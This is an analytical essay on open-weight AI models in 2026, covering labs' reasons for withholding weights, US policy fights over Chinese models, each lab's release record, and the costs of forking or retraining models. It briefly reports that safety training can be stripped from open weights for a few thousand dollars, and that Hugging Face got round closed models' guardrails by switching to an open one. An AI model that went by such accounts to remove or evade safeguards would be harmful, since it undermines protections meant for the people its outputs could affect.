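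A lab that runs a model on its own servers can close an account, add a filter or take the model offline. In June 2026 the US government switched off Anthropic's Fable 5 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). No government could switch off a model that thousands of people had already saved. Users can also remove the safeguards that a developer trains into an open model. The House committees put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for a recent Zhipu model. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open weights, acknowledges that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

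How much this matters depends on what open models can do. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. In September, according to the House committees, an American lab found that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A single lab that withholds its weights may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only a few months. For this reason, Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the testing would have to be global.

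Supporters of open weights reply that people who protect computer systems need capable models too. RedMonk gives the example of Hugging Face, which sought help from closed models during a cyberattack. Their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used Zhipu's open GLM instead. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example is biology, where an attacker might quickly weaponise a virus while vaccines and other defences would take years. The Hugging Face case shows that defenders sometimes benefit, but it doesn't show which side benefits more, and the answer may differ between software and biology.

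Other critics question the labs' motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed labs stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, calls this regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei says he has never aimed to protect American companies from competition.

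### How to tell safety from commerce

A lab's safety argument for withholding weights can be right even if the lab profits from it, but the lab's motive helps predict what it will do. A lab that withholds weights for safety should publish them when tests show little danger, whereas one protecting its income would find another reason to wait.

Whether a lab releases its weaker models helps show why it withholds its best ones. Publishing an old or small model adds little danger if better ones are already free to download. OpenAI published gpt-oss and kept its main models closed, which fits safety and commercial motives equally well, because the most capable model is usually also the most profitable. Withholding the weaker models too is stronger evidence of motives other than preventing misuse. Anthropic has kept its models closed, and the risk of misuse hardly explains why it has not published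 an early version of Claude. It might have other reasons that are not purely commercial, such as keeping its methods from Chinese labs, but those are different from the argument that released weights are dangerous.

A second sign is whether the lab gives up revenue. A lab that sells access to a model and keeps the weights loses nothing by citing safety. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview and also declined to sell access to the general public, forgoing revenue from a model it had already paid to train. That is fairly good evidence that it believed the model was dangerous, although such a decision also brings publicity.

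What changed before a lab reversed itself can help explain why it had withheld weights. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, partly for fear that people would use it to produce spam, and published it nine months later. Meta described Muse Spark in spring 2026 as "not suitable for open sourcing" and later released the weights of a newer version with a clause requiring large hosts to pay. That clause does not prevent misuse, so commercial concerns shaped at least the terms of the release. RedMonk thinks that safety reviews caused most delays in the early days of open weights and that commercial motives are now the more likely cause.

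A lab could remove much of the doubt by announcing in advance which test results would lead it to publish. Amodei comes close to this when he writes that testing should establish whether open models pose more risk. But he proposes a condition that every capable model would have to meet before release, and a lab could still keep a model closed after it met that condition.

### Governments and the proposed ban of July 2026

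The US government has supported open models but has also considered restricting Chinese ones. Its July 2025 AI plan said that an American open-source network could have "geostrategic value" and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models, according to Semafor. In the same year, officials considered several ways to keep American companies from using Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists a trade blacklist, an official warning, supply-chain rules, and an order that would have made American hosts liable for security breaches. Officials who worried about slowing innovation stopped all of them. A government panel also approved blacklisting DeepSeek, but the administration held off in June 2026 to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese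 firms*.

The release of Kimi K3 revived the idea in mid-July. Within a week, Kratsios had accused Moonshot of theft and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, *The New York Times* reported that the options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

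The industry answered on Friday 24 July with the letter on open weights. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend, and RedMonk counted 235 signatories by the end of the week.

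Many of the signatories had money at stake too. Nvidia sells the chips, and The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models. The August list includes Amazon, which hosts other developers' models, and DoorDash, which uses Chinese ones for free. It also includes Elastic and Redis, but not MongoDB.

OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, because it earns its money from closed models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune the day before the letter appeared that he did not support a ban. Signing also required little of OpenAI. The letter did not commit anyone to publish a model, and OpenAI continued to call for a national framework for evaluating new ones.

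Anthropic was the only leading American lab that did not sign. Amodei wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that a ban would do nothing about misuse, because people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for mandatory testing, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and action against large-scale distillation. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. This need not contradict Amodei's denial, since chip controls and action on distillation would restrict those rivals without banning open-weight models. An anonymous source told Axios that leading labs or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models every three to five months, but Axios did not name the labs.

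The administration backed off after the protests and turned to making American models more competitive. In early August it settled on a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the scheme covers closed models and explicitly does not restrict open ones after release. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation.

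Narrower measures have continued. A House bill from October would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them, and a Senate defence bill would extend a similar ban at the Pentagon to models derived from Chinese ones. In November the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Measures like these could make Chinese labs less willing to publish new weights, because a lab that releases weights to win foreign users gains less if large American customers stay away. They would not remove weights that people have already downloaded.

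Beijing could itself stop Chinese labs from releasing weights. The House committees say it has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, the labs it supports would have to keep their best weights in China, even if publishing them still made commercial sense.

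## What the labs released and withheld, 2023 to 2026

Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models lists four for 2023, all from Meta or the French lab Mistral, and four for 2024, two from Meta and two from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Chinese labs made five of the six models listed for 2025 and all four listed for 2026. Lambert used his own judgement to choose the models, but the shift toward Chinese labs is large enough that a different selection would probably show it too.

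Several labs have also changed course more than once, so calling a lab open or closed means little without a date.

### Meta

Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023, Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) says that open models set Meta apart and gave it influence over other developers, while its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

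This went well until Llama 4, which VentureBeat says received mixed reviews in 2025, followed by admissions of gaming benchmarks. Meta also previewed a much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, but never released its weights. In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rebuilt the company's AI work around a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and chose Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, to lead it.

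RedMonk sees a steady retreat from open weights over these years. Meta released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, released Llama 3.1's after 96 days, and never released Behemoth's. The 96-day delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because it apparently counts from April 2024, when Meta launched the smaller Llama 3 models but was still training the largest one and had no finished weights to release.

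The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but withheld the weights. Meta offered the model through its app and website, and to selected users through a private preview for developers (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). The announcement calls Llama 4 Maverick "our previous model", which is evidence against the "Llama 5" that some secondary accounts mention. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Muse Spark was even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because most developers could not buy access to it.

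Meta presented this as a pause. Zuckerberg said on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Shortly before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* reported that Meta planned to offer open versions eventually, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the open versions would not add new safety risks.

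Meta's own test results give the safety reason some support. Meta credited Muse Spark's refusal of dangerous requests to filtered training data, safety training, and guardrails around the model, and judged the risks acceptable "given its deployment context". Such guardrails run on Meta's servers and do not come with downloaded weights, so the April results could not show that an open Muse Spark would be equally safe.

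Meta returned to open weights in August. On the 5th it launched Muse Spark 1.2 together with a coding tool (Campbell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*). On the 10th it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, under Apache 2.0. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), published that day, describes the model as released and gives the commands for downloading and running it. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) also covered the release that day and welcomed the "clean" licence. RedMonk wrote in September that Glimmer's weights had been "coming soon" at the announcement, but it may have confused Glimmer with Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta had promised but not yet published.

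Zuckerberg explained the return in a roughly 6,500-word essay. According to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026), he warned that a few companies or governments might control the most advanced AI, and said that most other labs were building for institutions rather than individuals. He also defended distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". That is at least consistent with publishing weights, since anyone can distil a downloaded model. Nolan adds that Zuckerberg wanted American open models to beat Chinese ones, and that Meta may also have hoped to regain momentum and reassure investors after several disappointing models.

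Meta was slower to deliver the larger model. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported on 10 August that the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow "in the next few weeks". Meta released them as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, 66 days after the promise and 71 days after the model's launch.

Some of that time went into safety work. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a team at Meta, says the open version had extra training to make it harder to misuse when it runs without Meta's guardrails. Meta said the model met its safety framework's thresholds for release. Some observers suspected that the extra training had damaged the model. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it lowered the model's score by only about one point on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks. Neither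 Meta nor its PyTorch team says how long the safety training took, so it is unclear whether it accounts for most of the delay.

By 15 October, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced a better version, which went on sale on 2 September. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, three days before the weights came out. Developers can buy access to Muse Wonder, and subscribers to Meta's coding tool can use both, but Lambert counts them as closed.

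Despite their different version numbers, the open model and Muse Spark 1.3 share a base model, according to PyTorch. A base model is the product of the first and longest stage of training. The Wonder models have larger and stronger base models, which Meta has not released. Meta explained the October release by saying "we want everyone to have access to the best models", but it did not release its own best models. This is close to what Axios' sources said in the spring, that Wang intended to keep some of the largest models proprietary.

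Lambert calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin. He says that without it and Beam, Reflection AI's first model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. But he places Muse Spark Open behind Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out two and three months earlier, respectively.

### Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu

Alibaba built its position on open models. Lambert's list of models that researchers use includes Qwen2.5 (September 2024), Qwen3 (April 2025) and Qwen3.5 (February 2026). In spring 2026, however, Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only on its own cloud. At about the same time, Zhipu announced that GLM-5-Turbo would be closed.

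ChinaTalk took these launches as a sign that Chinese AI companies in general were closing their models because they needed income. That explanation came from ChinaTalk, not from either company, but it fitted what some other companies did. Tencent sold its main Hunyuan language models only through its cloud, and Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 closed although it had published older generations. ByteDance and Kuaishou also kept their leading video models closed.

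Over the next few months, though, the labs best known for open weights released some of the strongest open models available. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license in June, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Zhipu followed with GLM-5.3 in August. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max the same summer. Zhipu and Alibaba were the two companies whose closed launches had prompted ChinaTalk's article. GLM-5-Turbo now looks more like an exception among Zhipu's open models than the start of a move to closed ones.

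Alibaba only partly reopened, releasing the small Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0 but adding a hosting clause to Max's licence. It seems to have kept publishing small models even in its closed phase, since Hugging Face's August comparison of models people can run on their own machines includes a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. ChinaTalk had expected something like this when it wrote that smaller open models help Chinese companies win customers abroad but cannot fund the largest data centres.

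Moonshot has not withheld a main Kimi model in the same way. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with only a branding condition, and K3 a year later with a hosting clause. Lambert says labs use such clauses to negotiate a share of the revenue when other companies resell their models.

Zhipu has also tightened its terms. GLM-5.2 was released under the MIT licence, but Lambert says that GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. Few companies are that large, so the clause can hardly bring in much money from small hosts. It could be a safety measure, a way to keep some control over the largest users, or both.

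Moonshot and Zhipu then released fewer new models, and in mid-October Lambert asked where they had been since K3 and GLM-5.3. This was partly because American safeguards against distillation helped to delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5. A drop in releases therefore doesn't prove that a lab is withholding models, since it may be finishing fewer.

### OpenAI

OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in June 2018. It held GPT-2 back for nine months in 2019, citing the risk of spam and of offensive or racist output. GPT-3 was closed from its launch in 2020, and outsiders could use it only through a paid interface. OpenAI said that the income would fund its research, that most companies would struggle to run such a large model, and that controlling access would make it easier to respond to misuse.

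Two of those three reasons still apply to OpenAI's main models. The argument about size has weakened, because dozens of hosts now run models far larger than GPT-3 for anyone who pays.

After releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model for almost six years, until gpt-oss in August 2025. Gpt-oss is under the Apache 2.0 license, whose terms are among the most generous offered by any American lab. But OpenAI built it as a separate product and kept its main GPT models closed. Lambert's October 2026 timeline lists no newer open-weight model from the company.

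### DeepSeek, Google and Mistral

DeepSeek has been the most consistent of the large Chinese publishers. Lambert's timeline includes its V2 model in May 2024, V3 that December and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and lists the company's licence as MIT. RedMonk dates the commercial race between open and closed models from V3's release. Thirty-three days after that release, Nvidia's market value briefly fell by more than half a trillion dollars. DeepSeek could then have charged for access and kept its next weights private, but the record has no sign of a closed main model like GLM-5-Turbo or Qwen3.6-Plus.

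Google has kept Gemini closed and the smaller Gemma models open throughout. It loosened its licence with Gemma 4, moving from its own terms to Apache 2.0, without releasing a larger share of its best work. The largest Gemma 4 model in Hugging Face's comparison has 31 billion parameters, about the same as Meta's Glimmer.

Mistral became known for two open models it released in late 2023, Mistral 7B in September and Mixtral in December. By the end of 2025 it was using permissive licences for small models and a restrictive one for a large coding model. In October 2026 it announced Mistral Large 4 and its benchmark scores, but it had not published the weights by 17 October. Lambert notes that Meta released the weights of a stronger model before Mistral could release its own.

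### How common open weights are, and how late they come

RedMonk counted 96 models in September 2026 and found that 49 of them (51%) were open in some form, under terms ranging from the MIT licence to licences with a hosting clause. The tally counts every model equally, so one of IBM's small Granite models matters as much as Kimi K3. It shows that publishing weights is common, but it is weak evidence of whether outsiders can get the most capable models.

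RedMonk found that Chinese open models typically had 70 billion parameters or more, while American ones, such as gpt-oss, Gemma, Granite and Glimmer, were usually small enough to run on local hardware. Muse Spark Open, which came out a few weeks after RedMonk's article, is an exception among the American models, with 816 billion parameters. Meta says it fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would not fit.

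RedMonk also compared how long labs take to publish weights after they announce a model or make it available. Chinese labs typically took 10 to 14 days, while American labs often took 100 days or more, if they published the weights at all.

The Chinese figure is consistent with what is known about Kimi K3. Lambert dates its release to 16 July and lists it among July's open-weight models, so if the weights did come out that month, the delay was at most 15 days. A delay this short mainly affects hosts, who miss the first days after release, when demand for a new model is highest.

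The American figure is less reliable. The longest completed delay that RedMonk gives for Meta is 96 days, for Llama 3.1, and that probably includes time when the model was still being trained. Muse Spark Open was delayed by 71 days, and Glimmer had no delay. An average would also omit unpublished models such as Behemoth, which have no delay to measure.

A short delay does not necessarily mean that a lab is open, either. A delay can arise only when a lab first offers a model in closed form and later publishes the same model. OpenAI made gpt-oss for open release, so outsiders got its weights without waiting but learned little about the models OpenAI was selling. They waited ten weeks for Meta's Muse Spark Open, but then received a model that Meta's paying customers had been using. Meta's release is more useful to someone who wants to know how commercial models behave, despite the wait.

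### The labs compared

| Lab | Best model | Best open-weight model | Delay between launch and weights | Licence of the open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | Muse Spark Open | 71 days | Restrictive, with hosting clause |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 series | gpt-oss | None, made for open release | Permissive |
| Google | Gemini 4 | Gemma 4 | None, made for open release | Permissive |
| Anthropic | Claude | None | – | – |
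| Mistral | Large 4 | Older models | Large 4 still unpublished on 17 October | Permissive for small models, restrictive for some large ones |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | Typically 10–14 days | Restrictive, with hosting clause |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | At most about 15 days | Restrictive, with hosting clause |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 | Typically 10–14 days | Security review for the largest companies |
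| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | V4.1 Flash | Typically 10–14 days | Permissive |

*Position in late October 2026. The range of 10 to 14 days is RedMonk's figure for Chinese labs as a group, not for each lab. For DeepSeek, the table gives the newest model that Lambert compares with Muse Spark Open.*

Anthropic is the only entirely closed lab in the table, and it has never released the weights of a Claude model. None of the labs that once released weights has stopped for good. OpenAI came closest, with its gap of almost six years. Meta's pause lasted about four months, from the launch of Muse Spark to the release of Glimmer, and people could still download the Llama models during that time.

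Meta, OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models and publish weaker ones. Whether Mistral belongs with them depends on what it does with Large 4. The four Chinese labs publish the best models they are known to have, though three of the labs attach conditions to those models. Alibaba and Zhipu also have closed models, but by late summer their strongest releases were open.

OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba all resumed publishing model weights after a closed period, but none returned to its earlier policy. OpenAI used to publish its main GPT models and now publishes a separate model. Meta published the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, when it had no better model to sell. In 2026 it published Muse Spark Open three days after launching a stronger model. Alibaba again lets people download its largest model, but large hosts now need its permission to sell access to it.

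## Why a model is harder to fork than a program

If Moonshot or Alibaba stopped publishing weights, people would still have copies of their current models, and hosts could keep selling access on the existing terms. The same was true of Redis and Terraform, but their forks lasted because developers could improve the copied code and companies paid them to do it. Both conditions are harder to meet for a model.

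### Improving a copy

Valkey began with 29 regular contributors, and each could work on a small part of the program. One might fix a memory leak while another added a command. A reviewer could read each change, test it and reject it without touching the rest. Contributors can't divide up a model's weights like this, because training adjusts most of them at once and no block of numbers corresponds to a single feature. Two groups that fine-tune the same model cannot combine their results as reliably as two developers can combine their changes to a program.

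Separately trained versions of a model can sometimes be combined, though. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For the largest, the developers trained five specialised versions, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning. They merged the five sets of weights within minutes and kept most of what each version had gained. In principle, five separate groups could have trained those versions. But all five started from the same checkpoint, and the team needed another round of training after the merge to fix the remaining weaknesses.

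People who fork a model usually start with less than OpenTofu's developers, who had Terraform's complete source code. Most labs keep their training data and code private. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that many companies now share only the fine-tuned model, not the base model. That makes extensive further training awkward, since it can undo some of the behaviour that fine-tuning added.

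A model needs less upkeep than a database. The weights don't stop working when an operating system changes, and people can maintain the inference software as they would any other code. The main expense is therefore improving the model, not keeping an old one usable.

### What a year of work costs

If a software fork has 30 regular contributors, about as many as Valkey and OpenTofu had at first, and each costs an employer $250,000 a year, the fork costs $7.5 million a year. The actual cost is probably lower because many contributors also have other work.

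*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) calculates the compute cost of training a model by dividing the number of calculations in the training run by the number a chip completes in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. The chip it uses can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, achieves 15% to 35% of that in practice, and costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

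The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. At the middle value of each range, that amounts to 6.5 million chip-hours and a cost of about $15 million. The extreme values give costs of $7 million and $33 million.

Kimi K3 must have cost more to train than K2.5. Large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the amount of computation grows with the number of these active parameters. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), while K2.5 has 32 billion. If Moonshot trained both on the same amount of data, training K3 cost about $48 million.

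| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Software fork, 30 developers for a year | $7.5 million |
| Largest K2-Horizon model, main training run | $6 million |
| Kimi K2.5, training run | $15 million |
| Kimi K3, training run | $48 million |
| MiniMax, research computing for a year | $141 million |
| Zhipu, research computing for a year | $216 million |

*The first four rows are calculations from the assumptions above. The K2-Horizon row assumes six calculations per active parameter per token and leaves out the final, specialised stage of training. The last two rows are the companies' own figures for periods ending in 2025.*

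The companies that paid for Valkey could therefore afford a single training run. But the run that produces the published model is a small part of a lab's spending. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs made up 23% of MiniMax's research computing and 12% of Zhipu's. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

This is also why low cost figures for Chinese models can mislead. SiliconANGLE (2025) repeated a report that the 2025 model Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, answered that the number was not official and that research and experiments made up a major part of the cost (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

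A group that wanted to train a new leading open model every year would have to spend between two and 29 times the software fork's budget on computing alone. The low end assumes one run like K2.5's that works the first time. The high end is Zhipu's whole research budget for computing, which paid for several models. A fork could save some of this by copying methods that other labs have tested, but Denain and Wu looked for such savings and found only weak evidence of them. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, as one would expect of a company that copies what works, but Zhipu did not.

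### How far a frozen model falls back

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one.

If nobody improves the open model for a year, it falls 8 + 14 = 22 points behind. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart, differ by about 8 points. Measured in time, the open model's lag grows from four months to 16. Epoch's four-month figure is lenient because it counts an open model as caught up once the difference could be due to chance. On a stricter test, the lag starts at six months and grows to 18.

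Kimi K2 shows that the calculation is realistic. When Moonshot released it in July 2025, it scored 140.6, 7 points below OpenAI's o3-pro, the best model at the time. A year later, the unchanged K2 was 22 points behind the new best model, Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, and 17 points behind Moonshot's own K3.

The starting gap varies with the date and the task. Mozilla put it at only five points on 1 September 2026, shortly after K3 and Qwen3.8-Max came out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October. Epoch warns that its overall figure may be too small, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs do not always release their best models.

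A database frozen for a year loses much less. It misses a year of new features and security fixes. The fixes are urgent, but a few developers can write them. Otherwise it does the same job about as well as its competitors, and moving the data elsewhere is a lot of trouble. Vendors evidently think old versions stay competitive, since most that use the Business Source License wait three or four years before letting hosts sell a version freely.

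A frozen model doesn't get worse at what it could already do, either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A company that uses K3 to sort invoices could keep doing so for years. But its competitors could soon buy a much more capable model, and K3 would have no information about events after its training unless someone gave it a way to look them up.

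### Further training on old weights

The calculation assumes that nobody changes the model, but people start modifying released weights within days. Many of these changes make a model cheaper to run or more specialised rather than more capable. For instance, Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters, which would take up about 160 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. The compressed version that Raschka ran from Ollama, a tool for using models on one's own computer, needed only 48 gigabytes.

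Further training can do much more than this. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it further to produce the reasoning model R1, which scored 139.7 less than a month later, and kept building on the same foundation until V3.2 reached 146.5 in December 2025. The best closed model had scored 153.1 by then, which put V3.2 about 7 points behind instead of the 20 that separated it from the original V3. Epoch's estimates suggest that all this further training took only about a quarter as much computation as training V3 had. By Denain and Wu's formula, the extra computing would cost roughly $2 million to $6 million, depending on how efficiently the chips ran, not including the cost of experiments.

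This is good evidence that a fork could keep a model competitive for a year. It would probably be harder for outsiders, because DeepSeek had V3's data, its training code and the people who had built it. Also, half of the gain came at the start, from teaching V3 to reason at length, and most new models can already do that at release. Between R1 and V3.2 the score rose by about 8 points a year, a little over half the rate of the best closed models. DeepSeek moved to a new model, V4, in April 2026.

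Moonshot's K2.5 is an example that took more compute. Moonshot trained K2, which handled only text, on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. The score rose from 140.6 to 148.2 in six and a half months, which matches the pace of the best closed models. But the extra training took about half of K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly as many as Moonshot had already used to train K2.

Other companies also build on weights they did not train. According to Digital Applied (2026), the coding tool Cursor uses a model called Composer 2.5, which is built on Kimi K2.5 and costs $0.50 per million input tokens. Cursor has the two things a fork needs, a paying product and a reason to improve the model. But such a company has little reason to share the improved weights with competitors. Valkey's sponsors share their work because each gets the others' changes in return, and that exchange is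 less attractive when one company has paid for the whole training run.

### Replacement instead of forking

Users of open models may not need a fork if another lab publishes something better. Raschka describes ten open-weight releases from nine developers between 27 January and 17 February 2026. Llama users had better alternatives when Meta's line of models stopped. Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, and Meta published no successor to Llama 4 that year. Alibaba's Qwen3 came out three weeks after Maverick and scored 139.6. By the time Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, Kimi K3 had reached 157.3. Further work on Llama 4 could not plausibly have gained its users those 24 points.

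Replacing a model is also easier than replacing a database. Most models take in text and produce text, so a host can add a new one within days, and a customer can often switch by changing a line of code and retesting. Companies that have fine-tuned the old model lose more, because they have to repeat that work. Amazon forked Elasticsearch partly because its customers already depended on it. A host that dislikes a model's new terms can offer a different model, so it has much less reason to pay for a fork.

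Labs also copy each other's designs. Raschka notes that Kimi K2 scales up DeepSeek V3's architecture and that Mistral 3 Large uses the same architecture. GLM-5 adopted two of DeepSeek's methods for handling long texts. New models can therefore use ideas from a discontinued line, even if nobody trains the old weights further.

This substitute is weaker because it depends on other labs' decisions. A software community can maintain a fork without another vendor's help, but users of a discontinued model need at least one lab that is able and willing to publish a successor. These labs face many of the same pressures from hosts, investors and export controls, so several could stop releasing open weights at about the same time.

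Open-weight developers may also depend on the closed labs. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 tried to name the lab whose model had written a text. It was right about most texts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 but attributed nearly every Kimi K3 text to Claude. Similar style does not prove distillation, but US agencies including the National Security Agency have since reported that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

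### Who could pay for a successor

The Linux Foundation gave OpenTofu and Valkey a neutral owner. It could do the same for a model at little cost, but computing power would be scarce. The closest candidates to supply it are a few fully open projects, along with companies and states that fund open models for their own reasons.

The best-known fully open project is OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The US National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million to Ai2's open models and Nvidia another $77 million. The total is slightly more than MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. The larger model in *Olmo 3*, from November 2025, has 32 billion parameters. Epoch's September data don't include a score for it. Two good open-weight models of about that size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, scored 142 and 145 in April 2026, a level the best closed models had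 passed a year earlier. Olmo 3 is older than both and had less funding, so it is probably well over a year behind the best closed models.

Ai2 does not seem to be trying to close that gap. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers who want to use little computing power to study how models learn. These are useful to scientists, but a company could not use them to replace Kimi or Qwen.

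Marin, which began at Stanford in 2024, comes closest to working like an open-source software community. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that Marin's members share their discussions, code, data sources, and the results of both failed and successful experiments. Since experiments make up most of a lab's computing bill, publishing the failures could save other groups a lot of money. The non-profit Open Athena now does most of the development, with help from volunteers. Marin's 2025 flagship had 32 billion parameters, like Olmo's, so it is unlikely to be any closer than Olmo's to the best closed models.

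A public consortium trained Switzerland's Apertus with public money on public supercomputers. Its largest model has 70 billion parameters. For *Apertus 1.5*, the developers continued training the first version instead of starting again, and added the ability to handle images and other media. Public projects therefore use the same cheap method as DeepSeek, but they started from a weaker model. Apertus is also missing from Epoch's list and is probably more than a year behind.

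Chip makers have more money and a direct reason to spend it, because they sell the hardware. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 143.1 in June 2026, a level the best closed model had passed 14 months earlier, which is surprisingly weak for such a rich company. Nvidia may do better through the startups it funds, such as Reflection AI.

Among hosts, Alibaba has produced the strongest open model. Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, scored 156.4 in August 2026, about five months behind the best closed models. But Alibaba also owns the Qwen line, so it can close it whenever it likes. Competing hosts paid for Valkey as a shared product, and nothing quite like that has appeared for models.

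States may be the most likely sponsors of a large model that no single vendor controls. South Korea's Sovereign AI effort includes A.X K2, a 688-billion-parameter model from the telecoms company SK Telecom. Its developers trained it from scratch on about 8.5 trillion tokens, and Denain and Wu's formula puts the cost of that training run at only about $4 million. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that, in the developers' own tests, the model is competitive with leading open-weight models and beats them at some mathematics and Korean-language tasks. Developers' own comparisons tend to be flattering, so how far it really lags behind is uncertain.

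*K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, is the most serious fully open candidate. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters. Compared with four open-weight models from the summer, including GLM-5.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, it ranks first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks but is weaker at expert-level science. GLM-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch's index, the highest of the four. If K2-Horizon would score about the same, it is roughly a year behind the best closed models, which passed that level in November 2025.

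The university also published what someone would need to carry on without it, including 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training code and 68 checkpoints of the largest model. Another group could repeat the main training run for about $6 million, or avoid most of that cost by continuing from a late checkpoint. Either option would cost less than the assumed payroll of a software fork. But the group would get a model that is already a year behind, and would have to pay for its own experiments to build a better one.

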